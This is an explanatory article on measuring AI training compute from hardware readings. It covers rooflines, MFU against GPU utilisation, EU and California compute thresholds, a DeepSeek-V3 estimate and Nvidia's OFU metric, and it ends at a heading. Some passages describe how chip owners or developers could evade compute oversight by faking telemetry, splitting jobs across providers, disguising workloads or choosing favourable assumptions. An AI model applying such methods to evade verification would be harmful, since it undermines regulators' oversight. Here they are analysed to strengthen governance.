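# What hardware monitoring of AI compute can and cannot measure

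## Why a busy chip is not the same as a counted operation

Hardware monitoring of AI compute means using readings from computer chips, and from the power supplies and networks around them, to establish how much computation an AI developer performs, where, and for what purpose. Interest in it follows from AI's growing use of computation. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. Chips are also easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies make and nobody can copy. Some laws already attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

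Those laws measure compute in operations. An operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. An outsider can usually observe only how many chips ran and for how long, how much electricity they drew, or what fraction of the time they were reported as active. The simplest of these measures is the chip-hour, which is one chip allocated for one hour, however much it calculates. Converting chip-hours or kilowatt-hours into operations requires knowing what the chip was doing during that time, and it may have spent much of it moving data.

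### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip that does large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the usual example, and Google's TPU is another. For measurement purposes, an accelerator has three parts.

On an Nvidia chip, most AI arithmetic runs on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single instruction. A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) derive the peak rate of the company's H100 chip from its design. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, the tensor cores in each block complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, for a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. That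 figure applies to formats that use 16 bits to represent each number, such as BF16, and it doubles for the 8-bit format FP8.

Main memory holds the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. Its capacity limits how large a model fits on the chip. Its bandwidth, the bytes per second that can travel between memory and the arithmetic units, limits how quickly those units get data to work on. For the H200, a successor to the H100, Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of capacity and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which is slow compared with the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, points out that memory cells work in tens of nanoseconds while transistors switch in less than one, and that memory has improved more slowly than computation.

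Links to other chips come third, and they limit how well many chips can work on one model. An H200 exchanges data with its immediate neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second. Links beyond that group are much slower. The lecture slides *Scaling on GPUs* describe H100s in groups of eight, where each chip has one 400-gigabit network card to reach chips outside the group. That is 50 gigabytes per second, about a hundredth of the H200's memory bandwidth.

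### The roofline model

A formula for how fast a program can run on such a chip comes from Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, who devised it for the ordinary multicore processors of the time:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

"Operations per byte moved" is how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from main memory. A program is memory-bound if it does so little with each byte that the arrival of data limits its speed, and compute-bound if it does enough that the arithmetic units are the limit. On a graph of attainable rate against operations per byte, the line slopes upward for memory-bound programs and is flat for compute-bound ones, which gives the roofline model its name. The slope and the flat line meet at the "ridge point", the fewest operations per byte that can keep the arithmetic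 units fully busy.

Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second, but a footnote in its datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) reads "With sparsity". The figure applies to matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip, which most AI work does not have. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second gives a ridge point of about 206 operations per byte. A program that performs one operation per byte can therefore reach at most 4.8 trillion operations per second, or 0.5% of the peak, and one that performs 100 operations per byte can reach at most 49%.

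The ridge point has risen sharply. Williams and colleagues put it at 1.0 operations per byte for one AMD server processor and 4.4 for its successor. For Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, Pedersen and colleagues give a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, and Lockwood, in online notes on data-centre hardware, lists 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which puts the ridge point at around 312. Software therefore has to do more arithmetic on each byte it moves from memory to stay compute-bound.

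Language models can do this because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, works through the case. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it multiplies B tokens at once by a D-by-F matrix of parameters in BF16, which uses two bytes per number. This takes 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes for the inputs, parameters and outputs. When B is much smaller than D and F, as it often is, most of those bytes are parameters, and the ratio is roughly B operations per byte. Which side of the ridge the work falls on therefore depends on how many tokens share one reading of the parameters, and an H200 needs about 206 to reach the ridge.

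The required number of tokens also depends on the number format. If both the parameters and the arithmetic go from 16 bits to 8, the peak rate and the arithmetic per byte both double, so the textbook's figure barely changes (from 240 to 243 on a TPU). If only the stored parameters shrink to 8 bits and the arithmetic stays at 16, the figure halves to 120. An observer who does not know the format can therefore misjudge both the peak rate and the ridge.

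The roofline is an upper bound, and a program can fall far below it for reasons the formula leaves out. According to the textbook, even H100s and Nvidia's newer B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak.

### Six operations to train, two to run

The standard estimate of how many operations a model needs uses its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass (running the model to get an output) takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed. For every matrix, this takes two more multiplications of the same size, one to get the gradient for the parameters and one to get the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for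 its own calculation. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, and training about 6 in total. EleutherAI, a research group, writes the result as C = 6PD, with P parameters and D tokens of training data. It sets this equal to the number of chips times the actual rate of each times the duration. The first expression comes from the model's design and the second from observing the hardware, and much of the difficulty of hardware monitoring lies in determining the actual rate.

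The rule has known exceptions. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model. For a model about 8,000 wide, attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens, so the omission is small for short texts and serious for very long ones. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only those. Epoch AI adds that the usual two-to-one ratio of backward to forward compute can rise to three-to-one when batches are small, because the compute for updating the parameters is spread over less data.

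### Training and serving, stage by stage

The comparison of stages below assumes a 4-billion-parameter model in BF16 on an H200, with 16,384 tokens per chip in each training step. It uses the rates given above and leaves out intermediate results.

| Stage | Operations | Arithmetic at peak rate | Data moved | Transfer time | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 131 trillion | 133 ms | 8 GB | 2 ms | Arithmetic |
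| Backward pass | 262 trillion | 265 ms | 16 GB | 3 ms | Arithmetic |
| Exchange of gradients | Very few | Under 1 ms | 8 GB, over the network card | 160 ms | Links |
| Optimizer update | About 0.05 trillion | Under 1 ms | 112 GB | 23 ms | Memory bandwidth |
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 16 trillion | 16 ms | 8 GB | 2 ms | Arithmetic |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.008 trillion | 0.008 ms | 8 GB | 2 ms | Memory bandwidth |
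| Decode, one token each for 64 users | 0.5 trillion | 0.5 ms | 8 GB plus stored attention data | 2 ms or more | Memory bandwidth |

Training does nearly all its arithmetic in the forward and backward passes. Each time the chip reads the parameters from memory, it uses them for thousands of tokens, so both passes are far beyond the ridge point.

In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different data, so the chips must combine their gradients before any of them can change a parameter. This takes little calculation but moves a lot of data. Engineers try to overlap the transfer with calculation by sending one layer's gradients while the chip is still calculating the next layer's. In the table, 160 ms of transfer would fit inside the 265 ms backward pass. (A real exchange sends more than one copy's worth of data, though part of it travels over the faster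 links.) When the overlap fails, the tensor cores sit idle while chip-hours accumulate. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option switched on. The option added a check to every exchange between chips, and because the check ran over slow processor-to-processor connections, it left the tensor cores idle for most of each step. Removing the option raised their utilisation measure two and a half times.

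The optimizer update comes last and changes the parameters. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If all these values are 32-bit numbers, the chip reads 16 bytes per parameter, performs perhaps a dozen operations and writes 12 bytes back. That is less than half an operation per byte, so the update is about as memory-bound as any work on such a chip. It is brief only because it happens once per step, regardless of how many tokens the step contains.

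Serving a model to users has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, so the prompt's many tokens share each read of the parameters, as in training. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Lockwood explains that for every token the chip reloads the model's parameters and the stored attention data (the "KV cache", which saves it from recomputing results for earlier tokens). With a single user, the arithmetic in the table takes 8 microseconds and the reading takes about 1.7 milliseconds, so the tensor cores have work for about half of one per cent of the time. The chip is still busy throughout, and the user gets answers as fast as the memory allows.

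Operators get more operations from each byte read by batching, which means serving many users from one reading of the parameters. But each user needs a separate KV cache, as the research institute imec notes, and this limits the gain. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache for an 8,000-token conversation with a mid-sized model takes up 8 gibibytes. An H200 would need 1.8 milliseconds to read it, and would have to do so again for every token. Adding users does not raise the operations per byte for this part of the work, and the textbook concludes that attention in decode is never compute-bound. How close real services come to these limits has to be measured, and depends heavily on their traffic.

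### What "utilisation" refers to

Model operations are the operations that a model's mathematics requires, and the 6PD formula estimates them from the model's size and the data processed. Executed operations are those the chip carried out, and there are nearly always more of them. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so some of the arithmetic is padding. A run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy repeats some steps, and the first attempt at those steps is discarded work. The largest routine difference comes from recomputation. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. Pedersen and colleagues found this difference in a model that generates images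 and video, where the training software reported 26% utilisation and the chips' counters showed 34%. Counting the recomputation raised the software's figure to 33%. The chip does carry out these extra operations, but whether to include them in the total depends on what one wants to count.

Utilisation in this sense, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is model operations per second divided by the peak rate. If the 4-billion-parameter model trains at 16,000 tokens a second on each H200, each chip performs 384 trillion model operations per second, an MFU of 39%. That would be respectable, since Narayanan's lecture slides on large-scale training report 41% of peak for a 340-billion-parameter model on 6,144 GPUs. However, Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks across a group of large clusters inside Nvidia, against the 35 to 50% they consider healthy.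 A chip at 50% MFU performs two and a half times as many model operations per hour as the same chip at 20%, but a bill in chip-hours would not show the difference.

The monitoring tools that come with the chips also report "GPU utilisation", which, unlike MFU, is the share of time during which the chip was running any program at all. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared the two measures in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip, each run on a single chip, varying how many texts the chip processed together. With one text at a time, MFU was around 1%, while GPU utilisation on the Nvidia chips was 40 to 55%. With 128 texts, MFU was 28 to 44%, depending on the chip, and GPU utilisation was near 90%. On the one AMD chip, GPU utilisation was 100% throughout. Power draw was also a misleading guide to useful arithmetic, though less so. With one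 text it was still about 60% of its level with 128, although the chip did only a small fraction of the useful arithmetic.

Enskat and Wiesner attribute the collapse at the low end to memory bandwidth, but that is probably only part of the cause. Each text was 512 or 2,048 tokens long, which by the roofline calculation should be enough to make the matrix multiplications compute-bound even with a single text. The optimizer update, spread over so few tokens, must take a larger share of the time, and the gaps between small tasks may too. These were modest models on single chips, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a large cluster. The direction of the result very likely will, because a counter that registers only whether a program is running cannot measure how much arithmetic the program does.

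### Four questions and three settings

A rule about AI compute may depend on how many operations a developer used, what kind of work the chips did (training a new model, say, or serving an existing one), where the chips are, or who is using them. Each requires different evidence. The gap between activity and arithmetic is most damaging when counting operations. The same gap can help identify the kind of work. If training keeps the tensor cores full and decode keeps the memory busy, the difference may show up in external readings. Location has nothing to do with arithmetic, and a chip that is switched off for most of the day could still, in principle, prove where it is. O'Gara and colleagues discuss such proofs mainly for export controls, as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. The chip itself is least useful for identifying who is using it. A data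 centre in a permitted country can rent its machines to a customer anywhere, and a reading of clock speed or power draw looks the same whoever the customer is.

How far a measurement can be trusted also depends on who takes it and who is being measured. The easiest case is when the operator (the party running the chips) reports honestly, because the operator knows the model's design, the amount of data and the number format, and can calculate model operations directly. The remaining problems are mistakes and definitions, as with the recomputed forward pass.

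A cloud provider monitoring a customer knows less, because it does not normally see the customer's code. It can collect telemetry from its machines, which is the readings that chips report about themselves, such as power draw, memory use and clock speed. The infrastructure team in the Nvidia study had a similar problem inside its own company. Only about 20% of workloads had been set up to report their own utilisation, so the team had no such figure for the remaining 80% of GPU time. Unlike those users, a paying customer might have something to hide, and could split a large job across several accounts or providers so that no provider sees it as a whole.

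Monitoring is hardest when the verifier, an outside party checking what the chips are used for, does not trust their owner. The owner controls the machines that produce and transmit the telemetry, so the telemetry itself may be false. One answer is attestation, in which the hardware cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, software or readings. But a signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of the chip that makes it, and O'Gara and colleagues want that protection to withstand physical attack by well-resourced opponents, potentially including states. The owner can also disguise the work without tampering with the instruments, for instance by running pointless multiplications so that one kind of job resembles another. If the count of chips is right, the verifier can still rely on their peak rate as an upper limit. An H200 cannot perform more than about 3.6 × 10^18 BF16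 operations in an hour, or twice that in FP8. There is no matching lower limit, because a chip can be allocated for an hour and do almost no arithmetic.

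## Adding up a training run for a legal threshold

Current compute laws leave the counting of training compute to developers, who have the information that outsiders lack. Developers still have to decide which operations to include and, if they estimate the total from chip time, what utilisation to assume. Either choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

### Where the lines are

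The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

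The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations. The figure goes back at least to Executive Order 14110, a federal order that has since been revoked. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a developer cannot wait until the run ends to add up its compute. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have additional duties.

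The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, left the European threshold unchanged. It mainly postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the summary of changes in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not mention the compute threshold. (Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, probably by mistake, since the document is dated 18 July 2025 and has the same 10^23 criterion.) The Commission could change the threshold through a delegated act. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. California's definitions are due for annual updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

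The European rules also require a forecast. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes the method. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its total, but it carries the burden of proof, and making the argument does not suspend its duties.

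### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute. A recital of the Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts towards the total. The European Commission generalizes this into a rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also lists some kinds of compute to include and exclude, and may change that list as the technology develops.

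| Work | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters went into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation (teaching a smaller model to imitate a larger one) | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
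| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can matter a great deal. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

Most of these distinctions depend on why the developer did the work, which hardware readings cannot establish. A forward pass in a safety evaluation runs on the same circuits and uses as many operations as one that writes training data, but only the second counts toward the threshold. The developer might also decide later to train on the evaluation's outputs. Counters on the chips would add up everything, including failed experiments and recomputation, so a perfect count of executed operations would usually exceed the legal total. Identifying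 which operations count requires the developer's own records.

The exclusion for distillation looks like the easiest one to exploit. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and distil it into a smaller model whose total stays under 10^25 operations. The operations the parent uses to generate private training data for the smaller model do count, but they may be few compared with those used to train the parent. As a partial safeguard, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute.

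The definition is narrower for the lower threshold, 10^23, where the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This seems to exclude the generation of synthetic data. The same model therefore has two European totals, one for each threshold.

The Commission's list does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The general rule almost certainly covers it, since developers use it to improve capabilities and it changes the model's parameters. The answers resemble private synthetic data, so the operations used to generate them should count even if the developer discards them. It is less clear whether running a reward model to score the answers counts, because the exclusion covers only the training of such models. California's law explicitly counts the original training run and "any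 subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Orrick's summary does not mention synthetic data, though, so a developer may not be able to use one figure for both jurisdictions.

The EU treats later modification of a model differently depending on who does it. Anything the original provider does to the model after the start of the main pre-training run, even after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training alone can push a model over the threshold months after it goes on sale. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25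 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a separate, fixed threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, just under a third of the bill's main threshold.

### Two ways to estimate

The European Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and describes two. Its hardware-based approach is

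C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this reduces to the familiar C = 6PD. The Commission requires providers to count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision, so an FP8 multiplication counts for as much as a BF16 one.

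That last rule makes the total independent of the number format, but the AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, whereas SB 53's refers to "integer or floating-point operations". Developers sometimes run models in integer formats to generate text more cheaply. If they train on that text, California's wording clearly covers the integer operations used to generate it, while the EU's, read literally, does not. The Commission would presumably reject that literal reading, but the guidelines do not settle the question.

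The guidelines do not define "GPU utilisation" either. Monitoring tools use the same term for the share of time that a chip is active. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, that share was two to three times the MFU even when the Nvidia chips were well used, so a provider who used it to calculate training compute could overstate the total by the same factor. The Commission very likely means something close to MFU, since it assumes 50% in its own examples and exempts recomputation, which MFU also leaves out.

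Averaging across different types of chip can also produce an error. Under the guidelines, a provider with a mixture of chips multiplies the average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips, by an average utilisation. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and run at 20%, and the other half have a peak of 300 trillion and run at 50%. The true average rate is 174 trillion per chip, but multiplying the simple averages gives 226 trillion, about 30% too high. Calculating each type of chip separately avoids this error.

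The condition for using the architecture-based formula, 6PD, rules out very little. A footnote in the guidelines treats a dense model as large enough for 6PD if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Any model with a billion parameters meets this condition, even with an input of millions of tokens. But 6PD leaves out attention, so it misses half of the total compute at around 64,000 tokens in a model about 8,000 wide. The footnote probably should have referred to the model's width instead of its number of parameters. A provider who relies on the footnote for long-context training could be well outside the 30% margin.

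One of the Commission's worked examples shows the risk of assuming a utilisation rate. "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Using a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If 6PD is right for this model, that total implies about 108 trillion tokens of training data, three times as many as for any other model in the Commission's list. The developer may have used that much data, or the chip-hours may include work that the formula doesn't count, but it seems more likely that the chips ran far below 50% utilisation. The architecture-based method would have been a useful check, but it needs a token count, which the Commission doesn't give for this model.

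### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allows such a check because its December 2024 technical report gives the inputs for both methods. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips but the same peak rate for this kind of arithmetic.

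The parameter method gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is a third of the EU's 10^25 line and about 3% of the American one. The figure leaves out attention, which adds relatively little at the text lengths typical of pre-training.

The hardware method starts with 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by this gives an average of about 343 trillion model operations per second on each chip. That is 35% of the BF16 peak of 989 trillion, but only 17% of the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the large matrix multiplications and higher precision for some other parts, so neither peak is strictly correct. The developer can use either, as long as its utilisation figure is based on the same peak. An outsider who has read that 35% utilisation is typical and knows that the run used FP8 will multiply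 the FP8 peak by 35% and overestimate the total by a factor of two.

| Method and assumptions | Total for pre-training |
|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| All parameters and tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip time, BF16 peak, 20% utilisation | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, BF16 peak, 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, BF16 peak, 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, FP8 peak, 17% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
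| Chip time, FP8 peak, 35% | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, FP8 peak, 50% | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, BF16 peak, 100% | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, FP8 peak, 100% | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Every row uses the same training run, that of DeepSeek-V3. Combining the Commission's assumption of 50% utilization with the FP8 peak puts the model within about 5% of the EU threshold, though its true total is probably a third of the threshold. The parameter method produces the largest error. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models the formula is meant for. DeepSeek-V3 is not dense, and applying that definition to it gives a total six times the threshold.

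Comparing the two methods exposes this mistake. To perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at more than three times its FP8 peak, which is impossible. The comparison is worse at catching smaller errors, since any implied utilisation between 20 and 50% would look plausible.

The two rows at 100% are upper limits that hold however well the chips ran. If an outside verifier could be sure that DeepSeek had used only BF16, the chip-hours would prove that pre-training stayed below 10^25 operations, though with only 5% to spare. If DeepSeek could have used FP8, the chip-hours no longer prove this, because the run would have passed 10^25 at 53% utilisation. Utilisation that high would be very good for FP8 training, but the chip-hours alone cannot rule it out.

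### How errors in utilisation pass into the total

The hardware formula multiplies its terms, so a given percentage error in U produces the same percentage error in C. A provider that assumes 40% stays within the Commission's margin only if the true figure is between 28 and 52%. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% across Nvidia's own clusters, which is outside that range. A provider with similar clusters that assumed a "typical" 40% would report twice the true total.

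Knowing the type of chip and the model is not enough to convert chip-hours into operations accurately. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected detailed execution records of language-model workloads on GPUs and TPUs. They found that the same workload on identical hardware could run up to three times slower with one training framework (the software that divides the work among chips) than with another, even after searching for the best settings for each. In that case, the slower run performs the same model operations in three times the chip-hours. A regulator that applied a standard utilisation to both runs would attribute three times as much compute to the developer with the slower software, even though its model would be no more capable.

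A provider can avoid this by measuring its utilisation, but it has to count the right operations. Training software usually calculates MFU from a formula for the model's operations, and Nvidia's engineers have found errors in some of those formulas. A figure from the chips' own counters will normally include recomputation, which the EU total leaves out. In the extreme case where training repeats the whole forward pass, the provider would report 8 operations for every 6 that count. The Commission defines its margin relative to the reported figure, so this is an error of 25%, which is just inside the limit and leaves hardly any room for other errors.

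### Reinforcement learning

A utilisation figure from pre-training is a particularly poor guide to reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time writing answers one token at a time, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth. Suppose each token the model writes is also used once for training. Writing it takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 5% in writing. If a chip at peak speed does one operation per parameter in one unit of time, training takes 6 / 0.40 = 15 units and writing takes 2 / 0.05 = 40. The chips therefore spend 73% of their time writing, and their average utilisation is 8 / 55, or about 15%.

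A developer that applied its pre-training figure of 40% to all of those chip-hours would report 2.75 times too many operations. If it trained on only one answer in four and threw the rest away, the true average would fall to 8% and the overstatement would rise to five times. (Waiting for the longest answers to finish, or for a program to test the model's code, would lower the average further.)

The parameter method, by contrast, undercounts if the developer includes only the tokens it trained on. In the one-in-four case, 6PD captures only 6 of every 14 operations. A developer with good records can easily correct this by counting 2 operations per active parameter for every token written, kept or not, plus 6 for every token used in training. The hardware method can also work if the developer calculates writing and training separately, using the measured utilisation for each.

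A fixed discount for text generation would not be a good substitute, because MFU during generation depends on how many answers the chips generate at once, how long those answers are and how well the software handles them. Among the workloads that Ding and colleagues recorded, models serving users reached higher MFU than models in training, partly because the training set-ups needed more tuning.

This hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3. Its report gives about 5,000 chip-hours, or about 0.2% of the total, for everything after pre-training and the extension to longer texts. But if a developer spends as many chip-hours on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, an error of this kind could easily exceed the whole permitted margin.

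### When a rough figure is good enough

There is a reasonable case for accepting rough estimates, because the thresholds are themselves rough. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is not noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^25. At the rate the largest training runs have been growing, a 30% error corresponds to at most a little over two months of growth. Most models are far enough from the thresholds that an error of this size would not affect their legal status. DeepSeek-V3's total would have to be wrong by a factor of three to affect its status in the EU, and by a factor of 30 in California. Greater precision would also burden developers, especially smaller ones, and might threaten confidentiality if regulators asked for detailed records of each run. The EU can correct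 some mistakes, since a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Near the 10^25 threshold, however, the permitted 30% error makes it unclear whether a training run crossed it. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25. For any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side. Reporting two significant figures does not help, since the second figure is well within the error.

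The errors are also unlikely to be random. The provider chooses the method, the utilisation figure and how to treat doubtful items, such as scoring answers with a reward model, and it knows which choices lead to fewer obligations. It could report a total of 9.3 × 10^24 for a model whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The margin applies to the provider's "best judgement", which would be hard to disprove if the provider had documented its assumptions and each was defensible on its own. The provider has to formally notify the Commission only when its estimate reaches the threshold, so the Commission might never see those assumptions.

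One remedy would be to base the duty to notify on the top of the provider's range rather than on its central estimate. With a 30% margin, notification would start at a reported total of about 7.7 × 10^24, and the provider would have to show its calculations by both methods. This would bring in some models that are below the threshold, but notifying costs little compared with a training run of this size, and a provider that could show its true total was under 10^25 would have no further duties under the presumption.

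## Reading the chip's own counters: Nvidia's fleet-wide utilisation metric

A developer that estimates its training compute from chip time needs a utilisation figure, and an assumed figure can easily double the total. Counters in the chips could supply a measured figure instead. Pedersen and colleagues use two readings from any recent Nvidia chip to calculate a figure they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), without knowing what program the chip is running. They wanted to find waste in Nvidia's own clusters, but a cloud provider or regulator would also want a figure that doesn't depend on each user's software.

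### What "GPU utilisation" registers

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) confirms that GPU utilisation measures only time. It is the percentage of the sample period, which lasts a second or less, when "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program, or part of one, that runs on the chip. If a kernel ran without a break, utilisation would be 100% even if the kernel used only one of an H100's 132 processor blocks or spent nearly all its time waiting for data. The memory figure reported alongside is the percentage of time when the chip was reading or writing any data at all. Enskat and Wiesner trace the constant 100% on their AMD chip to a counter that works as an on-off flag.

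Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, offers more specific readings. Nvidia's *Profiling* defines "SM activity" as the share of time that a processor block had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all the blocks. This distinguishes a chip with one busy block from a chip with 132, but threads waiting for memory still count as active. Nvidia considers a reading of at least 80% necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip. Tensor activity, the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active, comes closest to measuring arithmetic.

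Counting each operation directly would be better still, and Nvidia's developer tools can do this. But someone has to set them up for each program, and they slow it down. Earlier versions were also unreliable. In experiments for Epoch AI on an older Nvidia chip, the P100, Marius Hobbhahn found that the profiler recorded no operations for some steps and counted one step of an image model 16 times. His tools also differed in whether they counted a multiplication fused with an addition as one operation or two, which changes the total by a factor of two. The newer profiler that Pedersen and colleagues used as a reference seems much better. For one common family of kernels, its counts matched their calculations to within 1,000 operations.

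### From active cycles to a share of the peak

For a given number format, a tensor core performs a fixed number of operations in each cycle that it is fully active. Tensor activity is therefore roughly the actual number of operations per cycle divided by the peak number.

The peak rate, however, is in operations per second and assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed. Chips often run slower to limit their power and temperature. A slower chip does the same work in each cycle but has fewer cycles per second, so the derivation multiplies by the ratio of the two speeds:

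OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

OFU approximates actual operations per second divided by the peak rate. Multiplying it by the peak rate and the duration gives the approximate total number of operations.

Clock speed has a large effect on OFU. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a long series of large BF16 multiplications on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 million cycles per second, against a maximum of 1,830 million for the tensor cores. At that speed, a chip whose tensor cores were active half the time would have an OFU of 37% and perform about 365 trillion operations per second. Using tensor activity alone would give 50%, which is 35% too high.

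An example in NVIDIA's documentation probably shows the same effect. A test program on an A100 chip kept tensor activity at about 93% while performing roughly 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of the chip's peak. The documentation doesn't give the clock speed, but a clock running at 87% of its maximum would account for the gap.

Because OFU reflects executed operations, including recomputation and padding, it can differ from MFU even when both are correct.

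### Testing it on single multiplications

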